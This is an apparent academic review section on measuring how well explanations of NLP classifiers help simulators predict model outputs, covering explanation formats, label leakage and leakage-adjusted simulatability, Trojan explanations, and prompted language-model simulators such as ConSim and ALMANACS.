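The claim about BART holds in 17 of 18 comparisons, where inserting symbols gives a larger gain than appending text. Averaged over all 18, the advantage is 1.8 points. The exception is SNLI with single tokens chosen by attention, where appending text gives a gain 2.4 points larger.

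The claim about BERT is too strong. Text insertion leads in 11 of 18 comparisons and symbol insertion in 7, and text is ahead by 0.7 points on average. Eighteen tosses of a fair coin would produce 11 or more heads about 24% of the time.

The 18 differences also vary in size. Twelve are 0.8 points or less and go in both directions. The other six are between 1.6 and 2.5 points, and all favor appended text. BERT may therefore do somewhat better with appended text, but this advantage is much less consistent than BART's with symbols.

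Changing the format can also change how the attribution methods rank. For BERT on SNLI, attention gives the smallest simulation gain under symbol insertion (0.6 points, against 1.9 for Shapley values and 1.1 for integrated gradients) but the largest under text insertion (3.1 points, against 1.8 and 1.7). The explanations and the task model's outputs are the same in both cases, so someone choosing an attribution method by simulation gain would reach opposite conclusions about attention depending only on the format.

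### Which kind of explanation comes first

Sun and colleagues conclude that span pairs help simulators most. They report that span pairs had the highest simulatability in 9 of 12 cases under symbol insertion, although their detailed results show 10. The results for both formats are:

| | Span pairs first | Mean gain, span pairs | Mean gain, token pairs | Mean gain, single tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
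| BERT, symbols | 5 of 6 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| BERT, text | 2 of 6 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| BART, symbols | 5 of 6 | 5.6 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| BART, text | 6 of 6 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

With BERT, which explanation type does best can depend on the format. With text insertion, span pairs, single tokens and token pairs each lead in two comparisons, so those results alone would give Sun and colleagues no basis for recommending span pairs. With BART, span pairs do best in either format.

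The reversal looks less dramatic in the mean gains, where span pairs rank highest in all four rows. In the four BERT comparisons that they lose under text insertion, they come second by 0.1 to 0.7 points, and differences that small could easily change sign if the simulators were retrained. The general conclusion about span pairs therefore holds when the format changes, but for BERT their lead over the next best type shrinks from 1.5 points to about 1.0.

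The order of token pairs and single tokens is less stable. BERT simulators gain slightly more from token pairs than from single tokens under symbol insertion, but slightly less under text insertion. BART simulators gain more from single tokens in both formats. Showing which words go together therefore does not reliably help when the explanation consists of isolated words. It does help with whole phrases, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the phrases' context and coherence. The lighter markup of span pairs may also contribute under symbol insertion, but it explains little under text insertion, where the explanation types add more similar amounts of text and span pairs still lead on average.

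Sun and colleagues conclude that researchers should keep the format the same when they compare kinds of explanation. That is necessary but not enough, because the BERT results show that the best kind of explanation can depend on the format chosen. Researchers who want to rank explanations would need to report results for several formats and check that the ranking holds across them.

### What the experiment leaves uncontrolled

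Sun and colleagues report one score per condition, with no confidence intervals or repeated training runs. As a rough estimate of the uncertainty, suppose exactly one of two simulators predicts the task model's output correctly on 10% of the test inputs. With 1,000 test inputs, the difference between their accuracies would have a 95% margin of error of about 2 points. With 4,000, which is more than the simulators can have been tested on, the margin would still be about 1 point. Two-thirds of the differences between formats for BERT are smaller than that, and variation between training runs would make the margin wider.

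The gains also depend on only four baselines, one for each combination of model and dataset. If a baseline simulator happened to train badly, all 18 gains measured against it would be too high. This error would not affect the comparison between formats, because both are measured against the same baseline.

Sun and colleagues also did not include a random-highlight control for simulatability, although they included random baselines for the other three properties they measured (faithfulness, agreement with human annotations and complexity). Pruthi and colleagues had found that random highlights alone could raise a simulator's accuracy by 4.7 points, although their simulators did not see highlights at test time. Without a random control, readers cannot tell how much of a 3-point gain comes from the choice of words. The control would be especially useful for comparing formats, because repeating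 words at the end of the input and bracketing words inside it might affect training differently, whichever words are chosen.

In the comparison between BERT and BART, the task model and the simulator always change together, so symbols may suit BART for at least three reasons. BART simulators may process brackets well. The attribution methods may produce different explanations for BART, which work better in place than in a list. Or bracketed words may help to predict the kind of outputs BART produces. An experiment in which BART simulators predict BERT's outputs using BERT's explanations, and BERT simulators do the same for BART, would separate the first reason from the other two. Sun and colleagues did not run this experiment. Even if they had, testing one model of each type could not establish that text works better for encoders and symbols work better for encoder-decoders.

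### Possible causes

The results give little support to input length as an explanation. FEVER inputs are longer than SNLI inputs, so if long inputs made appended text harmful, appending text should do relatively worse on FEVER. It does slightly better there with both models. BERT's average advantage with text rises from 0.6 points on SNLI to 0.8 on FEVER, and BART's average advantage with symbols falls from 2.1 to 1.5.

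Another possibility is that brackets and digits make the sentence harder to read. Single tokens and token pairs need the most brackets, and BERT gains the most from switching to text on these explanations, by 1.1 and 0.6 points on average, compared with 0.3 for span pairs. BART doesn't show this pattern, so if brackets do make reading harder, they seem to do so only for BERT. BART does better with symbols, by about 1.5 points for both single tokens and span pairs and 2.3 for token pairs.

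Repeating the important words could help or hurt. A second copy may make them more prominent to the classifier, which would favour text insertion. But the copies have lost their context, and a function word such as "a" means almost nothing in a list. Attribution methods sometimes pick such words, as Sun and colleagues note for prepositions. A simulator trained on a few thousand inputs might learn to use only one of the two kinds of signal, and which one could depend on the architecture.

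Differences in pre-training are harder to connect to the results. BERT learned to fill in masked words and to judge whether one passage followed another. BART learned to restore damaged text, including passages in which a single mask symbol had replaced several words. Both models saw mask symbols in the middle of sentences, so this exposure alone doesn't explain why only BART would have learned to cope with foreign symbols there.

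Inserted symbols are also used in relation classification, where a model reads a sentence and names the relation between two entities in it, such as a person and an employer. Researchers often put marker symbols around the two entities to indicate which pair BERT should classify. That practice, together with BERT's 18 positive gains under symbol insertion, makes it unlikely that BERT simply cannot use brackets, but the practice doesn't show which format should work better for simulation. Entity markers define the task, since a sentence may mention several people and employers, whereas a simulator can usually predict the output fairly well without markers. The markup in relation classification is also lighter, since two bracketed entities look much like one bracketed span pair, the explanation for which the format makes the least difference to BERT.

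All of these causes remain hypotheses. Some easy variations would help test them, such as removing the rank marks, appending random words, or bracketing each word of a span separately so that span pairs carry as much markup as single tokens.

### Writing the attributions as sentences

Both of Sun and colleagues' formats use a code that the simulator has to learn. A third option is to describe the attributions in ordinary language. Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023) did this in *Saliency Map Verbalization* for two BERT classifiers, one that labelled IMDb film reviews as positive or negative and one that sorted AG News articles into four topics. They computed the attributions with integrated gradients.

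The template method slides a window along the text to find groups of words with high importance. One search finds words that are close together, and another finds unbroken spans. The method keeps groups whose average importance passes a threshold, merges neighbouring ones, and favours those that account for more of the total importance. It then inserts the selected words into handwritten sentences, such as one saying that a certain span was the most important. The method needs no language model, and the words it selects always come from the text.

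A second method gives GPT-3.5 the text with a score in brackets after each word, along with the classifier's output, and asks for a brief explanation. These explanations read better but are less reliable. In one, GPT-3.5 changed "good premise" to "bad premise". It interpreted negative scores correctly in only 72.5% of the IMDb explanations.

In an automated test, Feldhus and colleagues used T5-large as the simulator. They measured its accuracy in predicting BERT's output from the input alone and from the input followed by an explanation:

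| What T5 received | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Input only | 97.62% | 92.58% |
| Input and the five most important tokens | 95.60% | 93.93% |
| Input and words from the search for nearby words | 96.00% | 94.10% |
| Input and words from the search for spans | 95.90% | 94.39% |
| Input and template sentences | 94.90% | 94.10% |
| Input and GPT-3.5's explanation | 81.25% | 70.00% |

Excluding GPT-3.5, explanations raised accuracy on AG News by 1.4 to 1.8 points and lowered it on IMDb by 1.6 to 2.7. The drop on IMDb roughly doubled the simulator's error rate, which was only 2.4% to begin with. Full sentences did no better than the raw output of the searches, with the lowest of the four scores on IMDb and a middling one on AG News.

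The loss on IMDb is odd, because T5 still had the whole review and could have ignored the explanation. Feldhus and colleagues say they trained a second language model as the simulator, but not whether they trained a separate one for each format. If they used a single T5 trained on inputs without explanations, the loss could come from unfamiliar input, as it did when Yao and colleagues gave a model explanations only at test time. If each format had its own simulator, the explanations themselves would be the likelier cause, perhaps because they distracted T5 from a review it could already classify almost perfectly.

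Feldhus and colleagues take GPT-3.5's low scores as evidence that its explanations add noise and are not faithful to the importance scores. But those low scores probably come from a different and much harder sample than the others in the table. They selected 80 IMDb texts and 120 AG News texts for a study with people, and GPT-3.5's scores of 81.25% and 70.00% are exactly 65 out of 80 and 84 out of 120. The other scores do not fit samples of those sizes. For example, 94.10% of 120 is not a whole number.

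Feldhus and colleagues chose the texts for the human study so that BERT was wrong on 25% of the IMDb reviews and 46.67% of the news articles. A simulator that always gave the true label would score 75% and 53.33% on these samples. T5 scored above both, so its results with GPT-3.5's explanations may not be poor. To judge them, we would need T5's accuracy on the same texts without explanations, which the paper does not report.

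Ten people with a background in computational linguistics predicted BERT's outputs using the same explanations, with seven people judging each text. On IMDb they were right 94.06% of the time with GPT-3.5's explanations, 90.75% with coloured heatmaps of the importance scores and 87.5% with template sentences. On AG News they did worst with GPT-3.5's explanations, at 77.60%, compared with 79.83% for heatmaps and 79.50% for templates. No participant worked without explanations, so these figures compare formats but do not measure a simulation gain.

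The results for the two datasets differ most where BERT was wrong. On misclassified IMDb reviews, participants predicted BERT's output correctly 84.65% of the time with GPT-3.5's explanations and 63.90% with templates. On misclassified AG News articles, the figures were 64.53% and 69.37%. GPT-3.5 had BERT's output when it generated the explanations. Feldhus and colleagues deleted the label and close synonyms but left in remarks about whether the output made sense. The explanations cast doubt on 11 of the 20 wrong outputs on IMDb but only 13 of the 56 on AG News. A participant who reads that the classifier's decision is hard to understand can infer that BERT did not choose the obvious label. That leaves one possible label on IMDb, which has two, but three on AG News, which has four.

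## When an explanation gives away the answer

Feldhus and colleagues deleted the label from GPT-3.5's explanations of BERT's predictions, but a reader could still work out from the remaining remarks that BERT had not chosen the obvious label. This is a case of label leakage, in which the explanation lets the simulator identify the output without learning anything about how the task model reached it.

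Free-text explanations can leak the label without naming it. In the violin example, "the hypothesis follows from the premise" means the same as "entailment". The explanation "someone who plays a violin is a musician, and a street is outdoors" is less obvious, but a simulator could still guess the label from the form of the sentence without seeing the premise or hypothesis. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) points out that explanations of the form "A is a B" tend to go with entailment, and "A is not a B" with contradiction. Explanations for neutral pairs have stock phrases too, as in "You can not infer they are at church", which a person wrote about a scene with a clergyman.

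Leakage is more obvious in multiple-choice questions. One question asked what marathon runners might be prone to if they push themselves too hard, and the options were passing out, death and exhaustion. A model explained its answer with "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". A reader could pick the right option from this explanation without seeing the question.

Leakage distorts the simulation gain because a correct prediction counts the same however the simulator arrived at it. If a task model ended every explanation with its own label, the simulator would reach 100% accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues avoided this by withholding explanations at test time. Hase and colleagues kept the explanations and corrected the score for leakage, calling the result leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS).

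### How LAS works

The simulator, a T5 model, makes three predictions for each example:

- from the input and the explanation together, written $\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, \hat{e}_i]$ when scored as right (1) or wrong (0)
- from the input alone, $\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]$
- from the explanation alone, $\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid \hat{e}_i]$

One simulator makes all three predictions. During training, Hase and colleagues randomly dropped the whole input or the whole explanation from some examples, so that the simulator learned to predict from either one alone. Without this step, it relied too heavily on the explanations and did worse on inputs alone than a model trained only on inputs, which would have inflated the measured gain from adding explanations.

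The prediction from the explanation alone is the leakage indicator, $k_i = \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid \hat{e}_i]$. If the simulator can name the output without seeing the input, the explanation counts as leaking ($k_i = 1$), and otherwise as non-leaking ($k_i = 0$). The next step is to calculate the simulation gain separately in each group, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$:

$$\text{LAS}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,k_i=g}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, \hat{e}_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]\Big)$$

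LAS is the plain average of the two gains:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1\big)$$

The subtraction removes what the simulator could already predict from the input. The grouping is meant to hold leakage constant and so isolate the effect of the explanation's content. Both groups get equal weight because leaking explanations are usually far more common and would otherwise dominate the result.

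Suppose a simulator predicts 100 outputs, and 90 of the explanations leak the answer. With the explanations, it gets 9 more of those 90 right than it would without them, but 3 fewer of the other 10.

| Group | Examples | Change in correct predictions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | +9 | +10 points |
| Non-leaking | 10 | −3 | −30 points |
| All examples pooled | 100 | +6 | +6 points |
| LAS | | | −10 points |

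LAS is negative because explanations that do not give the answer away make the simulator worse at predicting the model's outputs, even though the ordinary simulation gain suggests that the explanations help.

Some explanations leak more than others, so dividing them into only two groups is crude. Hase and colleagues therefore also sorted them by the probability the simulator assigned to the correct output when it saw only the explanation. Using anywhere from 2 to 100 groups typically changed the score by less than a point. The leakage indicator is weaker on their second dataset, CommonsenseQA, because the simulator, T5, was not trained there to predict from explanations alone, so the indicator depends on how it handled an unfamiliar kind of input.

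### Scores for people and for generators

Hase and colleagues scored explanations on SNLI and on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with three options each. People had written some of the explanations for both datasets, and for these the simulator had to predict the label that each explanation accompanied. The other explanations came from four T5 systems that differed in two respects.

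Two of the four systems were reasoning systems, which write explanations from the input alone, and two were rationalising systems, which are also given an answer to support. Either kind can be multi-task, where one T5 both predicts the answer and writes the explanation, or serial, where one T5 writes explanations and a second takes them as input before it answers. The serial rationalising system was new. It writes an explanation for every possible answer, and its second T5 then scores each answer with its explanation.

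| Explanations | SNLI: LAS | SNLI: simulator accuracy | CommonsenseQA: LAS | CommonsenseQA: simulator accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 98.36% | 14.73 ± 3.84 | 90.11% |
| Serial, rationalising | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 99.84% | 10.32 ± 3.39 | 88.53% |
| Serial, reasoning | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 93.87% | 3.76 ± 1.83 | 82.21% |
| Multi-task, rationalising | 4.34 ± 4.12 | 99.97% | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 92.31% |
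| Multi-task, reasoning | −15.83 ± 1.81 | 93.72% | −7.07 ± 3.59 | 81.05% |

The serial rationalising system comes close to the human explanations on both datasets, with overlapping intervals. Adjusting for leakage matters most for the multi-task systems. On CommonsenseQA, the multi-task rationalising system had the highest simulator accuracy, 92.31%, but its LAS was slightly below zero. On SNLI, simulators that read the multi-task reasoning system's explanations were 93.72% accurate, yet its LAS was −15.83. If its leaking explanations did not lower accuracy overall, its non-leaking ones must have lowered it by at least 31.66 points.

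Rationalising beat reasoning in all four comparisons, but for different reasons in the multi-task and serial designs. The multi-task reasoning system wrote non-leaking explanations that misled the simulator. This can happen when a model writes its explanation without reference to its answer, because the two can support different labels. The serial reasoning system's explanations tended to leak on inputs where the output was already easy to guess, so they could do little to improve the simulator's predictions.

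The −15.83 is less certain than its interval suggests, because the interval covers only the uncertainty from the sample of test inputs. When Hase and colleagues retrained all the models from two other random starting points, the same system scored −5.55 and −4.66. The other SNLI scores moved by less than 3 points, and the serial rationalising system's score stayed positive, at 4.93 and 5.14.

The same caution applies to their attempt to improve the scores by training. They added a simulator to the training of the multi-task systems and rewarded explanations that helped it, with a penalty for leakage:

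$$\alpha \log p(\hat{y}\mid x,\hat{e}) - (1-\alpha)\log p(\hat{y}\mid \hat{e})$$

The first term is the simulator's log-probability for the output given everything, and the second is its log-probability given only the explanation. With the more stable of two training methods, the multi-task rationalising system's leakage on CommonsenseQA fell from 85.58% to 75.21%. Of the four changes in LAS, only the reasoning system's rise on SNLI, from −15.83 to −10.08, was statistically significant. That system's LAS had risen more when it was retrained without the special reward.

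### What the two halves of the score measure

As measured with T5, explanations written by people leak the answer about 85% of the time on CommonsenseQA and 97% on e-SNLI. The e-SNLI test set has 9,824 pairs, so only roughly 295 explanations don't leak, but they determine half of the LAS score. One prediction in this group therefore affects LAS as much as 32 predictions in the leaking group. This is why the two rationalising systems have the widest intervals on SNLI. On the development set, the multi-task system scored 2.70 ± 8.59.

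When an explanation leaks, the simulator can by definition predict the output from the explanation alone, and it will nearly always be right when it also sees the input. So the gain in this group, $\text{LAS}_1$, is close to the simulator's error rate without explanations. If the simulator was already right on 93% of these inputs, $\text{LAS}_1$ will be about 7 points, whatever the explanations contain beyond the answer. Leakage therefore still raises LAS, although weighting the two groups equally limits its influence to half the score. If a system wrote only the label, the non-leaking group would be empty and LAS would be undefined.

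The non-leaking group is also mixed. Some of its explanations point to no particular answer, while others clearly support an answer the task model did not give. The simulator fails to recover the model's output from either kind, so its failure alone doesn't show that an explanation supports a different answer.

Leakage is not a fault in itself, as Hase and colleagues stress. A good reason for an answer often makes the answer obvious. "Someone who plays a violin is a musician" gives away the answer, entailment, but it is also what a reader would want to know if the task model relied on it. The leakage indicator cannot distinguish this explanation from a stock sentence that the model attaches to every entailment.

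Sia and colleagues object that a score of this kind depends on an outside model, so the same task model and explanation could receive two different scores. In Hase and colleagues' own checks, for example, using RoBERTa instead of T5 as the simulator on SNLI lowered the score for human explanations from 4.31 to −1.09 ± 2.69. The explanations and labels were the same, and the intervals do not overlap. Sia and colleagues instead propose a test that needs no simulator. They rewrite the hypothesis according to the explanation and check whether the task model's answer to the new version is consistent with the explanation.

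### How well people agree with LAS

Three of the LAS researchers acted as simulators for 600 examples, using explanations from people and from the serial rationalising system. They roughly balanced the sample across T5's categories because a random one would have contained few non-leaking explanations. For each example, one researcher saw only the input, another saw only the explanation, and the third saw both, making 1,800 predictions in all.

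T5's leakage classifications matched the researchers' in 468 of the 600 cases, with a rank correlation of 0.53 (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation). In 87 of the 132 disagreements, the researchers could recover the output from an explanation that T5 classed as non-leaking. Those 87 make up 41% of the 214 explanations in T5's non-leaking group, so this small group, which supplies half of LAS, contains many explanations that do leak to a person.

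The researchers and T5 agreed less on whether an explanation helped. Each example scores +1, 0 or −1, and the rank correlation between the researchers' scores and T5's was 0.29. Of the 159 explanations that helped T5, 50 also helped the researchers and 104 made no difference to them. The researchers could often predict the output from the input alone when T5 could not. In only 11 cases did an explanation help one and hurt the other. LAS is thus somewhat related to what helps a person, but the score for a single example is a poor guide to it.

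Hase and colleagues also collected 902 ratings from crowdworkers, who judged on a five-point scale how well an explanation showed why someone had picked an answer. The ratings did not follow LAS. On SNLI, leaking explanations averaged 3.18 where they had helped the simulator and 3.25 where they had made no difference. Leakage was the best predictor of a high rating and was associated with an extra 0.21 points on CommonsenseQA and 0.27 on SNLI. The simulator's accuracy with both input and explanation was significantly associated with the ratings only on SNLI.

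The instructions had told workers to give low ratings to explanations that merely repeated the answer, so they probably preferred reasons that make the answer obvious. Whatever the cause, this result lends little support to Sun and colleagues' claim of an established correlation between simulatability and how useful people find explanations, because the ratings correlated best with the part of simulatability that LAS was designed to control for.

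### Explanations that suffice on their own

LAS treats an explanation that reveals the answer by itself as leakage, but some pipeline systems require such explanations to work. In these systems, one model writes an explanation, and a second predicts the answer from that explanation without seeing the input. The explanation is faithful in a limited sense, because the second model bases its prediction on the explanation alone.

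Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, tested whether human explanations meet this condition. They trained T5 models on explanations alone, on inputs alone and on both. They scored predictions against the correct labels, not another model's outputs, so the scores measure how much the explanations help with the task. CoS-E is the set of human explanations for CommonsenseQA, and its later version has five options per question instead of three. The input-only figures below follow from the differences they report.

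| What T5 received | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | 90.95% | 69.16% | 61.75% |
| Human explanation only | 97.67% | 84.84% | 68.63% |
| Both | 98.72% | 90.42% | 80.84% |

On all three datasets, T5 did better with the explanation and no question than with the question and no explanation, though for CoS-E it still saw the answer options. On e-SNLI, adding the input to the explanation raised T5's score by only about one point. The annotators were told to write self-contained explanations, which probably accounts for much of the leakage there. On CoS-E v1.11 the difference was 12 points, which shows that explanations can also depend heavily on the question they answer.

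Explanations written by T5 gave away the correct answer less often. On CoS-E v1.0, a model trained on human explanations recovered the correct answer from 62.00% of explanations written by a joint model, which predicts and explains together, and from 53.47% of those written from the input alone. Adding these explanations to the input lowered accuracy by 6.21 and 12.11 points, respectively. When T5 answers wrongly and explains that answer well, the explanation counts as harmful under this scoring because it steers a reader away from the correct label. The losses therefore do not show that the explanations misrepresent the model.

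Wiegreffe and colleagues then looked for signs that a joint model's answer and explanation come from the same process. In one test, they added increasing amounts of random noise to the model's internal representation of the input. Answers and explanations broke down at about the same noise level. For a question about eating a hamburger with friends, the model kept answering "have fun" with a sensible explanation up to a noise variance of 15, but at 20 it gave neither that answer nor a sensible explanation.

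The other test used gradients to find the input tokens that mattered most for the answer, masked them, and retrained the model. This worsened the explanations more than masking random tokens did. Masking the tokens that mattered most for the explanation likewise made the answers worse.

Wiegreffe and colleagues describe both properties as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Leakage is one reason they are not sufficient. A model that picked a label for poor reasons and then wrote a stock sentence for that label could pass both tests, since anything that changed the label would also change the sentence.

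In the noise test, the explanations' contribution to accuracy fell to a minimum and then rose again as noise increased. This is probably because a readable explanation of the wrong answer misleads the simulator, while the simulator can ignore gibberish. A gain near zero can therefore come from an explanation with no usable content.

### Whether highlights leak too

Sun and colleagues were wrong to set leakage aside for input feature explanations, because the choice of highlighted words can encode the output, as Pruthi and colleagues' position code illustrates. A code for three labels needs only three different selections of words, and four tokens can be selected from a 20-token input in 4,845 ways, or 116,280 if their ranking counts.

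A highlight that carried no information about the task model's output could help only by pointing the simulator to something it had overlooked. It is therefore useful to ask whether the highlights convey the output through words that influenced it or through some incidental pattern.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines this problem in models with two parts: a selector that picks words from the text, and a predictor that sees only those words. The selector can decide on a label itself and signal it through the position of the selected words, the number of commas, or the absence of any words typical of the other classes. Jacovi and Goldberg call such cases Trojan explanations. Researchers often treat the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor had no other input, but this overlooks the selector's own decision.

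To see whether real models leave such traces, they trained a classifier only on which positions were selected, without the words. On IMDb reviews, it correctly predicted one model's decisions 69.1% of the time and another's 54.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. On AG News, its accuracy was between 35.4% and 42.4% for three models, compared with 25% for guessing.

Guessing is an easy baseline to beat, because the pattern is as long as the text, so the text's length can be read from it. On AG News, a classifier that saw only the full text's length and its counts of punctuation and capital letters reached 41.4%. The same counts did better when taken from the highlighted words than from the full text in all nine comparisons, by 0.8 to 6.6 points. This is stronger evidence that selection adds a modest signal, but as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, it does not prove that the predictors used that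 signal.

A highlight can also mislead when its words make sense. In one hypothetical example, a film review reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short". The selector classifies the review as negative because of "Iran", then passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which assigns the same label. A simulator shown "disappointed" would predict the output correctly but learn the wrong reason for it.

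Jacovi and Goldberg trace these failures to a mismatch between what the highlighting mechanism does and the meaning people give it, which they call its social attribution. A reader may assume that the highlighted words are a summary on which the model based its decision. They propose that the predictor first decide from the full text. The selector then picks words that lead the predictor to the same decision, so readers can take them simply as evidence for it. This stops the selection from causing the decision, but it doesn't stop leakage in a simulatability test, because the selector picks words to match a known output and the simulator sees those words.

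### A code that people could not read

*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) showed how well the choice of input words alone can convey a classifier's output. An explainer picks a few words from the input, and a simple simulator has to recover the classifier's output from them. On SNLI, the explainer picks words from the premise, and the simulator also sees the whole hypothesis. Most of the explainers were standard attribution methods, but Treviso and Martins also trained one jointly with the simulator to help it recover the classifier's output.

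They tried to discourage the explainer and simulator from settling on a trivial code by banning 127 common function words, training the explainer to approximate the classifier's internal state, and limiting how often it could see the classifier's output. On SNLI, the simulator's accuracy was 80.74% when the explainer never saw the output, 93.44% when it saw the output 20% of the time, and 97.49% when it always did. In all three conditions, the explainer selected words only from the premise.

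On IMDb, full access also reduced the variety of words the explainer selected, with entropy falling from 6.16 to 3.72. In bits, that is like going from about 70 equally common words to about 13. On SNLI, the variety hardly changed (9.81 against 9.01), so a check for repetitive vocabulary would have shown little sign of a problem there.

With the limit at 20%, Treviso and Martins compared the trained simulator with people on 200 examples from each dataset, with two people judging each one:

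| Explainer | SNLI: simulator | SNLI: people | IMDb: simulator | IMDb: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing words in turn | 73.50% | 72.50% | 94.00% | 89.25% |
| Gradients | 72.50% | 65.75% | 84.50% | 73.50% |
| Attention | 76.50% | 72.00% | 93.00% | 89.25% |
| Trained with the simulator | 93.50% | 58.00% | 98.50% | 96.75% |

On SNLI, the jointly trained explainer worked best for the simulator but worst for people, who said they were unsure about 65% of its examples. The simulator had evidently learned to use the choice of words in a way that people could not follow. On IMDb, people did almost as well as the simulator because the explainer picked words such as "great" and "excellent", which give away a positive verdict to anyone. Testing with people can therefore reveal when an explainer passes the answer to the simulator in a code people can't read, but not when it gives the answer away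 in ordinary language.

The attribution methods that Sun and colleagues used are less prone to private codes, since nobody trained them to help a simulator, but they can still produce regular patterns. If attributions for contradictions tend to fall late in the hypothesis, for example, a trained simulator can learn that pattern without learning why the task model chose contradiction. Following Jacovi and Goldberg, one could test for this directly by replacing every word with a placeholder, keeping only the positions and ranks of the highlights, and comparing a simulator's accuracy with that of one given random highlights. This test would matter most for symbol insertion, because the brackets show the simulator exactly where each important token was.

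## Language models that predict without using the explanation

Treviso and Martins showed that a trained simulator can learn to read answers from a code that people cannot follow. A large language model, by contrast, can already classify film reviews or biographies without further training, so as a simulator it may predict the task model's output by classifying the text without using the explanation.

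Researchers prompt a language model to act as the simulator instead of training one. Prompting takes little compute and only a handful of examples, but the simulator's prior knowledge also affects the measurement.

### Three phases in one prompt

*ConSim* divides the prompt into three phases:

1. In the initial phase, the simulator receives a description of the task, the class names and, optionally, a global explanation, which describes the task model's behaviour as a whole.
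2. In the learning phase, it sees 20 texts with the task model's outputs and, optionally, a local explanation of each output.
3. In the evaluation phase, it predicts the outputs for 20 other texts. It gets no explanations of these, because they could leak the answer.

The explanations consist of concepts, which here are directions in the space of the vectors that the task model computes just before its final layer. An extraction method finds these directions. The prompt describes each one by the words that activate it most and uses plus and minus signs to show how strongly it counts for or against each class.

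In one example, the task model is a T5 classifier that reads short biographies from the BIOS dataset and picks one of ten occupations. Two concepts count towards "dentist", one represented by the words "dentistry", "dentist", "dental", "tooth" and "teeth", and the other by "patel", "bangalore", "delhi", "nagar" and "india". Without the second concept, the simulator would not predict that signs of an Indian setting may push this classifier towards "dentist". But it needs neither concept to predict the classifier's output for a test biography that begins "Dr Shaileshwar Kumar practices at Oro Care Dental Clinic".

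*ConSim* used GPT-4o-mini as its main simulator, running more than 23,000 prompts for about $7. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro repeated a smaller set. Non-negative matrix factorisation came first among the extraction methods with all three simulators. In the full GPT-4o-mini experiments, explanations from two older techniques for compressing data, principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition (SVD), led to worse predictions than no explanation.

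Those rankings combine results from prompts that show the real class names and prompts that hide them. GPT-4o-mini scored about the same with and without explanations when the prompts showed the real names. The paper's interpretation is that the model "shortcuts the task and ignores concepts".

To justify using language models in place of people, *ConSim* cites *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), which repeated one user study with language models as the participants. Qwen 2 72B reproduced six of the study's nine statistical outcomes, including all those on predicting a system's output. One study of two similar kinds of explanation is weak evidence, and *ConSim* concedes there is no proof that people would produce the same ranking.

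### Questions with no right answer

Two years before *ConSim*, *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of yes/no questions that have no objective answer, so a predictor could not rely on knowing the right one. The questions cover topics such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. Each is a written scenario with five slots filled in, and the test questions include phrases that never occur in the training questions.

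The task models were two language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each test question, GPT-4 was given the ten most similar training questions, along with the task model's probability of answering "yes" to each and, in most conditions, an explanation. GPT-4 then predicted the task model's probability of answering "yes" to the test question. Mills and colleagues scored the predictions by their KL divergence from the task model's actual probabilities, so lower scores are better.

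None of the four kinds of explanation reliably improved the predictions. For one task model, the average divergence was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 to 0.10 with them. For the other, it was 0.08 without explanations and 0.08 to 0.10 with them. In the best case highlighted in the paper, contrasting examples reduced the divergence on questions about sycophancy from 0.19 to 0.15. On questions about situational awareness, the 7-billion-parameter model's own written explanations raised the divergence from 0.12 to 0.27.

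Mills and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 could use a good explanation. They replaced the task model with a simple formula that scored each of the five phrases and combined the scores using fixed weights. GPT-4's predictions diverged from the formula's outputs by 0.54 without an explanation, 0.30 with a rough description of which phrases mattered, and 0.16 with the exact weights and the scores of the training phrases. A prompted simulator can therefore apply an informative explanation to new inputs, at least when the rule is this simple.

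Ten people made the same kind of predictions on part of the benchmark, and the explanations gave them no clear overall benefit either. But on hiring decisions, some explanations helped people and made no difference to GPT-4.

### Small gains when the class names are visible

Poché and colleagues, including two of the creators of *ConSim*, ran the most extensive test of its protocol. They used six text classification datasets and added two kinds of explanation to the concepts: attributions, which gave the importance of each word in the learning examples, and rationales, which a separate language model, Qwen3.5-2B, wrote for the same examples.

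The simulators were Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each sample contained 20 texts that the task model had classified correctly and 20 that it had got wrong, split between learning and evaluation. There were 50 samples for each dataset, or for each subset of classes when a dataset had too many classes.

They tested concepts in three prompts: a global explanation without examples, a global explanation with examples, and a global explanation with both examples and local explanations. The table shows how each explanation changed the score compared with the same prompt without an explanation.

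| Simulator | Concepts (three prompts) | Attributions | Rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Higher in all three | Higher | No significant change |
| Gemma-4-12B | Higher in two | No significant change | No significant change |
| Phi-4 | Higher in all three | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Lower in two | Lower | Lower |

For the first three simulators, average scores were around 0.64 to 0.68, and concepts typically raised them by one to three percentage points. Scores varied much more than that between datasets and samples. With Qwen as the simulator, ten attribution methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, were statistically indistinguishable. When Pruthi and colleagues used trained simulators, scores for such methods differed by a few points, so prompting a simulator may be a less sensitive way to compare them than training one.

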